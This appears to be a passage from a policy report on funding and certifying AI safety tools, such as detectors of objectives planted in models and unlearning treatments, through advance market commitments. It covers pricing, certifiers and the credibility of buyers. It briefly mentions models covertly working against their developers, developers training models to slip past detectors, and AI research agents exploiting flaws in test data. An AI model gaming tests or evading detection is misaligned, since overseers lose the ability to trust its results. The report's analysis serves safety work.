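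The certifier could receive a flat fee from the escrow account that holds the buyer's money, whether the tool passes or fails. Fixing the fee in advance would also stop the certifier from charging more to a supplier that badly needs its approval. The buyer and supplier could agree on a shortlist of certifiers at signing and choose one by lot when the tool is ready. Random selection would do less for AI than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year, because only a handful of organisations could run an acceptance test for an interpretability tool.

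Back-checks need only one other competent organisation. Suppose a tool finds 12 of the 20 planted objectives, and a lenient certifier invents four more successes to reach the pass mark of 16. If a second organisation repeats the audits for eight of the 16 reported successes, chosen at random, it has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the invented ones. At the limits in the draft profile, the eight audits would take 320 expert hours and $160,000 of computing. A repeat will sometimes disagree with an honest result, because a tool that finds an objective once may miss it the next time. A mismatch should therefore lead to an inspection of the certifier's records before anyone imposes a penalty.

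### Who could do the job now

The closest experience to certifying an AI safety tool comes from organisations that examine developers' models and their claims about risk.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has the best access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now has "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

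METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also disagreed with them. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it relied on had too small a sample. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

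These reviews are expert judgements about a developer's argument, whereas a certifier applies a fixed rule to someone else's product. METR also depends on developers' goodwill for access, which could make it awkward to certify a tool that embarrasses them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Experts it spoke to also worried that the two companies choose their own reviewers.

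OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not findings that OpenAI merely dislikes. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

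Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers, which is close to certification. But Apollo also offers a monitoring product, so it could compete with a supplier. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, is an obvious candidate supplier. The contract should bar a certifier from bidding for the same fund or holding a stake in any bidder. Because the field is so small, that rule will exclude some of the most capable people.

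The UK's AI Security Institute has the most relevant experience with this kind of test, from its sandbagging game. As a government body, it doesn't need fees from suppliers, but it needs developers to cooperate. It also gives grants for alignment research, so it might have to test a tool it had paid to develop. The government may also be reluctant to assign scarce staff to a foundation's contract.

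For unlearning, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is a natural candidate because it knows which biological knowledge is dangerous. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. However, it has the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers of access, where an evaluator needs approval to publish. A developer that buys an unlearned model wants to call it safe, so it shouldn't be able to suppress a failing result. SecureBio would need at least the second tier, where the developer can only ask for redactions. Even then, the contract should bar anyone from redacting the verdict.

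Other new organisations are working on what an audit should be. Miles Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes his institute as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, no standards exist yet for auditing AI safety, and AVERI has proposed levels of assurance that rise with the auditor's access. A contract could adopt these levels so that each certificate shows how much access the auditor had. AVERI is better placed to write such rules than to run the tests itself.

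The UK government is also trying to create a market for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for research, pilot projects and prototypes. The fund is part of a wider plan that also covers professional standards, skills and information sharing. It focuses on eight industrial sectors, so only part of it is likely to help anyone test frontier models for hidden objectives. It could still help train the staff a certifier would need.

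Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly check, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A purchase contract would give a certifier a claim to check, but it wouldn't settle the methods. The certifier therefore has good reason to publish its evidence with its verdict, apart from details that would give away a test still in use.

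### When the developer won't release the model

To run the acceptance test on a private model, the certifier has to train copies of it with planted objectives and let the supplier's tool read their internal activity. If the developer won't release the parameters, the simplest remedy is to do this on the developer's premises. But even METR's access to Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, and most interpretability tools can't be fitted to a model without some knowledge of how its layers are arranged. The developer would have to disclose at least that much under a confidentiality agreement.

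On-site testing takes a lot of skilled labour. Auditing 20 planted and 20 clean models could take 1,600 expert hours, and a comparison group working without the tool would double that to 3,200 hours, or 20 person-months at 160 hours a month. That is nearly as much as Apollo's whole project at OpenAI. The developer might also see the secret tests, which matters if it makes a rival tool or wants its own models to look clean.

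Technology may eventually protect both sides. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting run by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes several methods. Confidential computing runs the model in an encrypted environment and produces evidence that the expected model and code are loaded. However, the certifier has to trust the chip maker, the method offers limited protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware, and it isn't yet generally practical for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a model produced a given output without revealing its parameters, but they have historically taken vastly more computing than running the model. A third method reruns a sample of the model's work and compares the results, which is tricky because the same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated on a graphics chip.

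According to the same summary, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. A certifier could use this proof immediately to check whether the model the public uses is the one on which the tool passed.

Some developers will refuse anyway. The certifier could then test the tool on open models and say so on the certificate, although the buyer would learn less about the models it cares about most.

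### When the tests leak

Even a careful organisation can come close to a leak. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material within small internal groups, but in August it disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached anything sensitive.

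A certifier should divide the answers among different staff and keep a spare set of test models. It could also put a different false entry in each copy of the answer file, describing an objective that none of the models has. If a supplier's tool reports that objective, the entry identifies the leaked copy. Building a spare set costs money even if nobody uses it, but discovering a leak after the test is much worse, because repeating the 40 audits would take up to 1,600 hours and $800,000 of computing. The contract should make the supplier pay for the repeat if its own staff obtained the answers, and the fund pay otherwise.

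### When a certificate turns out to be wrong

The threat of losing their licences didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. Penalties for a bad certificate will have little effect unless someone repeats some of the tests.

Heavy penalties also cause problems. Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 per test and must repay a $5 million contract whenever it passes a weak tool. Before counting its own costs, it would lose money on weak tools if more than 4% of them passed. A tool that finds only 60% of objectives would pass the 20-model test by luck about 5% of the time, even if the certifier did everything right. Few nonprofits would accept those terms, and one that did would look for reasons to fail any doubtful tool.

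The certifier should be fully liable for fraud and repay its fee for carelessness, but owe nothing for mistakes it makes despite taking care. Part of its fee could also depend on back-checks, as in Gujarat, with the same deduction for wrongly failing a tool as for wrongly passing one. If the supplier cheated, it should return the money. Otherwise, it should keep past payments and lose only future ones until the tool passes again. The buyer then bears the cost of honest mistakes, which gives it a reason to pay for a bigger test at the start.

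The certifier should also keep a public register of certificates and mark those it has withdrawn. Otherwise auditors might go on trusting a tool long after the buyer has stopped paying for it.

### Settling disputes

Many disputes will be about grading. If the planted objective was "favours whatever raises its test score" and the auditor reported "flatters its users", someone has to decide whether that counts as a correct answer. Before the test begins, the certifier should seal a written description of each objective, with examples of acceptable answers. Two graders who don't know which answers came from the tool can then mark all the answers, and a third can settle any disagreement.

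A supplier that fails the test should have 30 days to appeal, but only on the ground that the certifier broke the agreed procedure, for example by running an old version of the tool. If suppliers could get a new test just by disputing the score, weak ones would routinely appeal.

The certifier can correct obvious errors itself, but an arbitrator with no role in the test should decide other disputes so that the certifier doesn't judge its own work. The arbitrator can examine the disputed models in confidence. If the supplier's lawyers also need to see them, the certifier must retire those models and build replacements. The losing side should pay for the replacements. A small supplier may not be able to afford that risk, so the contract should cap what it can owe, and the fund should cover the rest.

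## Price, volume and payment terms

Vaccines are sold by the dose, and each dose costs something to make. A tool that detects hidden objectives in AI models costs almost nothing to copy once it works, so it has no obvious unit of sale. The buyer has to choose one, and that choice limits how many units the supplier can sell and therefore how much it must earn from each.

### Choosing a unit of sale

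Barder, Kremer and Williams (2006) describe a conflict in pricing medicines: high prices encourage research, and low prices let more people use the result. An advance market commitment can serve both aims, because donors pay for the research and users pay little. The conflict is sharper for software. At the draft profile's limits on expert time and computing, an audit costs about $26,000 if the experts charge $150 an hour. If the supplier charged $500,000, an auditor who could afford only $50,000 would go without the tool, even though providing it would cost the supplier very little.

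A licence is the simplest unit of purchase. The buyer pays for every auditor or developer that installs the tool. But a licence costs nothing to issue, so a supplier could give hundreds to companies that never use the tool and collect from the fund for each one.

Payment per audited model rewards use, which gives the supplier a reason to train auditors and fix bugs. This payment also gives the supplier a reason to treat every minor update as a new model, or to audit the same model for three different clients. The contract would need to list the eligible models and pay for only one audit of each.

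Paying the supplier for each model generation covers the expensive recurring work of adapting the tool. But the supplier earns the same whether auditors use the tool once or a hundred times, so the contract has to require user support separately.

The buyer can also pay an annual fee that lets every approved auditor use the tool without limit. Each additional audit then costs only what it takes to run. But the buyer can no longer tell from sales whether anyone finds the tool useful, so someone has to judge each year whether it is still worth the fee.

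For unlearning, the treated model is the obvious unit of sale, since each treatment uses a lot of computing and staff time. The difficulty is the small number of sales.

### How big the fund has to be

Suppose an audit tool costs $20 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, the supplier receives a single payment after three years. Investors who want a return of 15% a year will need a payment of

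$20 million × 1.15³ ÷ 0.25 ≈ $122 million

The $20 million investment has to grow to about $30 million in three years. Three out of four such investments return nothing, so the successful one has to pay for all four.

The payment is very sensitive to the odds of success. At one in two, it falls to $61 million, and at one in ten it rises to $304 million. A delay of five years instead of three raises it to $161 million. The relevant odds are the investors' own estimate, which a buyer can only guess.

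If the buyer's money earns 5% a year, the buyer has to set aside about $105 million now. There is a 75% chance that no tool works and the buyer gets everything back, so the average cost in today's money is about $26 million. A $20 million grant to the same team would buy the same chance of a working tool for less. The commitment is the better deal only if the buyer would have given the grant to a weaker team, one with less than a 19% chance of success.

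At $500,000 an audit, $122 million pays for about 243 audits. How long the supplier would need to sell them depends on what counts as a frontier model. If five developers each matched Claude Opus's recent pace of six versions a year, they would release 30 models a year, and selling the audits would take eight years. If the buyer counted only models that take the lead on Epoch AI's capability index, about seven a year would qualify, and selling the audits would take 35 years.

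Eight years of sales are worth much less to investors than one payment in the third year. Thirty audits a year at $500,000 bring in $15 million. To investors who want a 15% return, $15 million a year is worth only $100 million even if it lasts forever, so they would never earn that return. To recover the development cost within five years of the tool's completion, the supplier would have to charge about $1.2 million per audit, and the fund would pay about $180 million in total. These figures leave out the cost of doing the audits.

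The buyer could add smaller and fine-tuned models to the list, since there are far more of them, but it would then pay mostly for audits of models that pose little danger. It seems better to recover the development cost through an annual fee than through the price of each audit. The buyer could pay about $36 million a year for five years to keep the tool working on five developers' models, and auditors could pay the running cost of each audit. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that new model designs permanently break the tool, the annual fee has to rise to about $51 million.

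Sellers of unlearning treatments would also struggle to recover their research spending. In the holdback example, a sturdy treatment left its seller at most $3 million per sale. A seller that had spent $20 million on research at the same odds of success would need about 40 sales to break even. There may not be 40 open-weight models in five years that are capable enough to be dangerous and whose developers are willing to have them treated. A buyer would probably have to pay for much of the research directly and use the commitment to buy the treatments.

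### Who bears which risk

The buyer must also decide when to pay and what happens if sales or prices are lower than expected. The table shows six common structures for the audit tool, with invented prices. In all six, the supplier bears at least part of the risk that its research fails.

| Structure | What the buyer pays | Supplier's main remaining risk | Buyer's main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
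| Fixed price on delivery | $500,000 for each completed audit | Too few models to audit | Paying too much if costs fall |
| Top-up with a tail price | $450,000 on top of the auditor's $50,000 until the fund runs out | Upkeep costs more than the tail price brings in | The supplier abandons the tool when the top-up ends |
| Payment owed whether or not auditors use the tool | 50 audits a year, used or not | The buyer defaults | Paying for audits nobody needs |
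| Contract for difference | The gap between the market price and $500,000 | Too few sales | A very low or manipulated market price |
| Milestone payments | Part of the price when the tool passes early tests | Failing the first test | Paying for a tool that never works |
| Annual subscription | A fixed fee for unlimited use | The buyer doesn't renew | Paying for a tool nobody uses |

A fixed price on delivery, as in Frontier's contracts, suits a seller that can count on enough customers. The supplier of an audit tool can't, because it needs a developer's permission for every sale. A take-or-pay obligation, which requires the buyer to pay for unused audits, moves that risk to the buyer. If the buyer promises to take 50 audits a year and developers release only 30 models, the buyer pays $10 million a year for the 20 unused audits. That might be acceptable to a buyer with some influence over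 developers, because it could recover part of the loss by persuading them to cooperate.

The tail price needs more care than it did for vaccines. Suppose that after the fund runs out, the supplier spends $1 million a year adapting the tool and $26,000 on each of 30 audits. It then needs about $59,000 per audit to break even. At a tail price of $50,000, nearly twice the running cost of an audit, the supplier would go out of business or stop updating the tool.

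Under a contract for difference, the buyer guarantees the supplier a price. If that price is $500,000 and auditors pay $200,000, the buyer adds $300,000. If auditors pay $600,000, the supplier returns $100,000. This works when many buyers and sellers set a market price that neither party controls. With one supplier and a handful of developers, the supplier could agree to charge a developer $1, perhaps in return for other business, and leave the buyer to cover the rest. The buyer shouldn't use this structure until there is a real market for audits.

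Milestone payments get some money to investors sooner. Suppose the tool must pass two stages, each with even odds, which gives it a one-in-four chance of success, and a small test after 18 months decides the first stage. If the buyer pays $10 million to a team that passes, the final payment can fall from $122 million to about $97 million. The buyer then has a one-in-four chance of paying $10 million for a tool that never works. The buyer's average cost hardly changes, so the main benefit is to small teams that couldn't raise three years of funding.

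### The English antibiotic subscription

England's health service pays some companies a fixed annual fee for access to new antibiotics, regardless of how much it uses them. Doctors hold these drugs in reserve because bacteria become resistant to drugs that patients take often, so a company paid per pack makes little from the most valuable ones.

Under NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, runs a panel that scores each drug. A drug that scores 50–59% earns £5 million a year from England. Each further ten percentage points adds £5 million, up to £20 million for a score of 80% or more. The company must guarantee supply and may not tie its sales staff's pay to sales of the drug. The contract lasts three years, and the health service can extend it to as long as 15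 years.

An investor who wants a 15% annual return would value 15 years of the top fee at about £117 million at the start of the contract. But NHS England promises only the first three years, which are worth about £46 million. It can also move a drug to a lower band, or end the contract if it decides the drug is no longer worth a subscription. A cautious investor would therefore put little weight on the later years. Companies can also sell the drug in other countries.

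For the scheme's pilot, NHS England signed contracts in 2022 with Shionogi, for cefiderocol, and Pfizer, for ceftazidime-avibactam, at up to £10 million a year each. About a year later, National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reported that the maximum fee could double to £20 million. The expanded scheme has a budget of £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. That would pay for five drugs at the £20 million maximum.

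The pilot shows that a health service can write and run such a contract, but it offers little evidence on whether these contracts encourage research. The notice for Pfizer's contract, NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, limited bids to drugs launched in the UK between 2017 and 2019, so the contract can't have led anyone to invent an eligible drug. The expanded scheme also requires drugs that already have UK approval or are expected to get it soon. It could encourage research only if companies trust that similar contracts will exist when their own drugs are ready. Some respondents to a 2023 consultation, summarised by NHS England, doubted that the payments were large enough to do so and wanted research grants as well.

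The expansion has also been slow. NHS England invited bids in August 2024 and planned to start the contracts in April 2026, but in June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the panel was still assessing the drugs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). A start-up with a finished audit tool might not survive a two-year assessment. NICE is due to write a "lessons learned document" and help design the next round, according to a listing on the procurement website Stotles, *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme*.

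Detectors of hidden objectives may become less effective with use, as antibiotics do. Each time a developer sees a detector's report on its model, it learns something about how to train a model that the detector will miss, even if it does not intend to cheat. A supplier paid per audit would want every developer to run the tool as often as possible. With a subscription, the buyer could reserve a detector for a few important audits without ruining its supplier. This is the strongest reason to prefer a subscription for at least some tools.

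The scoring bands would carry over less well. A buyer might want to pay more for a tool that finds 90% of planted objectives than for one that finds 70%, so that suppliers keep improving after they pass. But in a test with 20 models, a tool with a true detection rate of 70% will often score ten points too high or too low by luck. Ten-point bands would therefore mostly reward luck. The buyer needs either wider bands or a much bigger test.

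### Setting the price too low

As the pneumococcal calculations showed, underpaying can cost a buyer far more than overpaying. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any tool. If the higher price would certainly attract a supplier, a lower one is better only if the chance that it attracts nobody is less than

saving ÷ (value of the tool − lower price)

Cutting the payment from $122 million to $100 million saves $22 million. For a buyer who values the tool at $400 million, the cut makes sense only if there is less than a 7% chance that it deters every supplier. At $100 million, investors will take part only if they think the chance of success is at least 30%, so a small difference of opinion about the odds could leave the buyer without a tool.

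If the tool is worth only $150 million, the price cut justifies a risk of up to 44%. The advice to overpay therefore holds only when the product is worth far more than it costs. That was true of the vaccine, but nobody has shown it for an audit tool. Buyers should write down what they think the tool is worth before they set a price, so they can tell whether the advice applies.

A buyer could also find out how much suppliers need by offering, say, $80 million and raising the offer every six months until a qualified team signs up. Competing teams have a reason to accept before a rival does. If only one team could do the work, however, it would wait for the offer to rise, and the buyer would pay roughly what it would have paid anyway, but later.

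The lopsidedness also affects what users pay. Kremer and colleagues calculate that abolishing the 20-cent copayment for the vaccine would have been worthwhile if it had raised vaccinations by 5%, even if donors could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150. They suggest a "free sample" policy for new vaccines, since governments are slow to change their habits. Auditors, who already have cheaper, familiar methods, are probably slow to change too.

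They still see a case for a small copayment when a product is technologically distant, because the problem it solves may have disappeared by the time the product arrives. Their example is a malaria vaccine that becomes useless because genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes. For audit tools, the equivalent would be a change in training methods that stops models from acquiring the kind of objective the tool detects. Auditors could use the tool for free in the first year and pay part of the price after that.

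### One winner or several

If several teams work on the tool, the buyer is more likely to get it. But each team is less likely to be paid, so the fund has to be larger. The table assumes that every team spends $20 million and has an independent one-in-four chance of success, and that successful teams share the fund equally.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Fund needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
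| 1 | 25% | $122 million |
| 2 | 44% | $139 million |
| 3 | 58% | $158 million |
| 4 | 68% | $178 million |

Each additional team raises the buyer's average payout by about $30 million. The first team adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, but the fourth adds only about ten. In practice, the fourth would add even less, because teams in a small field tend to try similar ideas and fail for the same reasons. The results are the same on average if the first team to succeed takes the whole fund, as long as all the teams are equally likely to be first.

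The buyer could instead promise each team its own market. According to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, the US government's purchase guarantees for COVID-19 vaccines worked this way, so a company would still have had a market if a rival had finished first. For the audit tool, the buyer would have to promise $122 million per team. That makes sense when speed matters more than money, as it did in 2020.

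The designers of the vaccine pilot wanted several suppliers because they expected competition to hold down long-run prices and prevent shortages. Kremer and colleagues think holding back money for later rounds may have helped draw in the Serum Institute of India, which reportedly planned to charge $2 a dose, although the institute also had a lot of push funding. For a distant product, they see a disadvantage in reserving money for later entrants, since this reduces the reward for being first and could make the scheme much more expensive. The alternative is to pay a single winner and rely on a price cap, with penalties for interrupted supply, but such contracts are hard to write and enforce.

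For software, the price cap achieves most of what competition would, because one supplier can serve every customer at once. The bigger worry is that the supplier might go bankrupt or stop updating the tool. The supplier could deposit its source code with the certifier so that another company could take over if that happened.

A second tool is still worth having if it finds objectives that the first one misses. Two detectors that each find 70% would together find 91% if their misses were unrelated, and a developer that learned to evade one might not evade the other. To keep the first team's reward at $122 million and reserve 30% of the fund for a second tool, the buyer would need a fund of $174 million. The reserved $52 million wouldn't attract a team facing the original odds, but it could attract one after the first success if that success showed others what works. A team that needed only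 $10 million and had an even chance of success would invest for a reward of about $30 million.

The reserved money should go only to a tool that finds at least a set number of the objectives the first tool missed. Otherwise, the second winner will most likely be a close copy of the first.

### Must every developer have access?

A buyer that funds a tool's development should require the supplier to let any AI developer have its models audited on the same terms. Otherwise, a large developer might pay the supplier more than the fund does to keep the tool away from rivals, or to avoid being audited with it. A developer could also buy the supplier, so the duty to serve everyone should bind any new owner. If the new owner breaches this duty, the code held by the certifier should become available to other auditors.

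Developers can have their models audited without getting access to the tool. A developer that could run the detector privately, as often as it liked, could train its models until the detector found nothing. It would be safer for approved auditors to hold the software and report their findings to the developer. Developers would object that they need the tool during training, when a hidden objective is easiest to fix. The contract could give them an older version or a limited number of runs.

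The buyer of unlearning should offer it to every developer of a sufficiently capable open-weight model, including developers it dislikes, because the danger comes from whichever model is left untreated.

Equal access would be easier to finance if developers shared the cost. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund, so that assessors don't depend on money from the company they are assessing. Such a fund could take over paying an audit tool's annual fee after the original buyer's commitment ended.

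### When AI agents do the research

The $20 million development cost may soon be out of date. Several experiments in 2026 suggest that AI agents can already do some safety research very cheaply.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. They measured how much of the performance gap the agents closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

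However, one of the agents' best methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. The agents also exploited flaws in the test data. In one set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. They compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

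The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could try about 150 methods for each fault, while the humans couldn't revise theirs. The $4 also leaves out the cost of the chips for training. The agents could work only on faults with an established measure, and they improved their results on that measure step by step. When they had just one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalise.

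Other evidence suggests that costs won't fall evenly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes agents that wrote research papers for about $9 each, compared with about $1,040 reported for an earlier automated system. But writing a paper is a much smaller task than building a working tool. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent ran a ten-week project on neural-network design. About 90% of that time went on training models or waiting for computers, and a person still spent one or two hours a day overseeing the active phases. The paper doesn't claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

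The effect on the fund depends on how much of the cost is labour. If researchers cost $15 million of the $20 million and agents cut that part by 90%, development costs $6.5 million and the payment needed falls from $122 million to about $40 million. If researchers cost only $5 million, the same cut lowers the payment to about $94 million. Agents might also improve the odds of success, which would reduce the payment further.

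Not all safety research will get cheaper at the same rate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers using AI agents to help judge whether the next generation of models is safe. As Chen and colleagues summarise its argument, automated research can be dangerous when the results are hard to check, because the agents' mistakes can get past the humans supervising them. A tool for finding planted objectives is easier to check, since a test can score it. Agents could therefore produce many cheap candidates tuned to the practice models, and the buyer should expect to spend more of its money on secret tests.

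With a price fixed today, a late entrant might therefore receive $122 million for work that cost it a few million. Reducing the payment for each year that passes before delivery would limit this, but it would also penalize teams that start early and need more time. A team that starts now and takes four years instead of three needs $140 million to satisfy its investors, and would receive less than $122 million under such a schedule.

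It would be better to base the payment on when a team starts. A team that registers in the first year could lock in $122 million, and the offer to new teams could fall by a fifth each year, to about $97 million and then $78 million. Teams that start later can use better agents, so they need a smaller payment. To stop companies from registering early and waiting for research to get cheaper, the contract should cancel the locked price of any team that hasn't passed a small test within 18 months.

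Price reviews are riskier, because they can bring back hold-up. The antibiotic pilot allowed some adjustment, but only within a ceiling of £10 million a year. NHS England (2020) told bidders that going above the ceiling would mean ending the contract and starting a new procurement. For a company already receiving the maximum, a review could therefore lower the payment but not raise it.

The contract should exempt the reward for development from any review. The upkeep fee can change, because the supplier hasn't spent that money yet. The buyer and supplier could review this fee every year, based on what the supplier spent on adapting the tool the year before. The supplier could keep half of any saving for the first year, which would give it a reason to use cheaper agents. The fee should also have a minimum that pays for a few people who understand the tool well enough to repair it when the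 agents can't.

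## Which institutions could credibly commit to buy

The $122 million payment for an audit tool assumes that investors are sure the buyer will pay. If they see a 20% chance that it won't, they need about $152 million (122 ÷ 0.8) for the same expected return. If they see a 50% chance, they need about $243 million.

A supplier can judge a buyer's promise by four tests. The buyer must have set aside money that it can't spend on anything else, since in Kremer and colleagues' model a fund the donor can redirect gives the supplier no incentive. The promise must be enforceable, so that a supplier whose tool passes can get a court or an arbitrator to order payment. The buyer must still exist and still care in five years, and it must not gain by declaring that the tool failed.

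A commitment open to all is harder to make enforceable. In American law, someone who offers to pay for a result can usually withdraw the offer until another party begins to perform, and preparing to perform doesn't always prevent withdrawal. A court might decide that a start-up three years into research on a detector was still preparing. The buyer can remove this doubt by having teams register and sign a short agreement before they start work.

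The last test needs care because a buyer that gets unspent money back benefits from a failure, as it would from a forfeited holdback. An independent certifier prevents the most blatant abuse, but the buyer can still refuse an extension or dispute the choice of certifier.

### What carbon buyers did with their promises

Frontier's members have had four years to change their minds. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey founded the group in 2022 with a nine-year pledge, which Alphabet put at $925 million. Autodesk, H&M Group, JPMorgan Chase and Workday joined in 2023, and Frontier announced that the total had passed $1 billion. Salesforce joined later. Anthropic joined in June 2026, and Meta had left by then, according to Axios' *Carbon removal group boosts spending, adds Anthropic* (2026).

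Frontier had nine member companies in 2023, and only four of them (Stripe, Google, Shopify and H&M) are among the buyers it named for its second round. JPMorgan, McKinsey, Workday and Autodesk are still on its list of members.

The first round also seems to have shrunk. Frontier announced more than $1 billion for it in 2023, but subtracting the new $915 million from the $1.8 billion total leaves about $885 million. Meta may have withdrawn the unspent part of its pledge when it left. Outsiders can't confirm this because Frontier doesn't publish a breakdown by company, as Twidale noted of the second round in *Big Tech-backed coalition for carbon removal increases funding by $915 million*.

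Members' contracts are firmer than their pledges because each member signs directly with the supplier, so a company that leaves Frontier is still bound by the contracts it has signed. By October 2026, members had contracted $679 million of purchases, about 38% of the $1.8 billion. The other 62% is a statement of intent. Frontier's *How to participate* sets a minimum commitment of $10 million by 2030 and a yearly fee of 1.5% of the commitment. Apart from any prepurchases, a member that commits $10 million pays only $150,000 a year until a supplier delivers, and keeps the rest in its own accounts.

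The wider carbon market depends much more heavily on one company. Rink calculates that Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all disclosed purchases of long-lasting removal as of April 2026. S&P Global put Microsoft's purchases at more than 36.4 million tons, compared with about 1.8 million for Frontier, the second-largest buyer.

That month, Microsoft employees told some developers that purchases were on hold, in one case citing financial considerations, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Microsoft's chief sustainability officer replied that the programme "has not ended". But by mid-July the company had bought 8.55 million tons of credits in 2026, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026), which also reports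 that total sales fell 66% to 18 million tons.

If both percentages compare the same months, Microsoft's purchases fell by about 34 million tons and total purchases fell by about 35 million. Other buyers took roughly 10 million tons in each period, so they neither followed Microsoft out of the market, as some analysts had feared, nor made up for its lower purchases.

In the carbon removal market, signed contracts seem to have held up better than expected purchases. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that Microsoft staff told at least three developers that contracts under negotiation were being shelved. One sustainability executive told S&P Global that he wasn't seeing widespread renegotiation of existing deals, but at least one developer was advised to check its contract in case Microsoft tried to end it.

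A start-up should therefore rely on what a buyer has signed and treat everything else as a forecast. NDTV Profit links the retreat to Microsoft's rising spending on AI. Meta, which is building data centres with new gas power, has also quit RE100, a pledge to use only renewable electricity, according to GDN Online's *Meta quits clean energy pledge amid gas powered data centre push*. A developer that promised to buy safety tools would be paying from a budget under the same pressure.

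### Governments

Governments have the best record of paying for an AMC. They provided all but $50 million of the vaccine pilot's money, according to CGD.

Annual budgets make it difficult for government agencies to commit to future purchases. In the United States, Congress votes most agencies' money one year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. An agency therefore can't simply promise to spend $122 million on an audit tool in 2030. It could sign a contract that depends on future funding, but then the supplier bears the risk that Congress won't provide the money.

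Federal contracts also usually let the government terminate for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest of the contract. This limit would hurt the supplier of an audit tool more than most contractors, because its investors are counting on several times what the work cost.

Congress has made a longer commitment at least once. In 2004 it created Project BioShield to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, and gave it $5.6 billion in advance for ten years. Companies could see that the money existed before they invested. But a later Congress can redirect such funds, and over the decade lawmakers moved about $2.3 billion of the money to other purposes, including research. When the ten years ended, Congress switched to funding BioShield annually.

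BioShield's first large contract shows the risk of committing to buy a product that is far from ready. In November 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with payment on delivery. The vaccine proved unstable, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a clinical trial on hold. The department cancelled the contract in December 2006, after VaxGen missed the deadline for starting the trial. VaxGen later sold the vaccine to Emergent, which made the existing anthrax vaccine.

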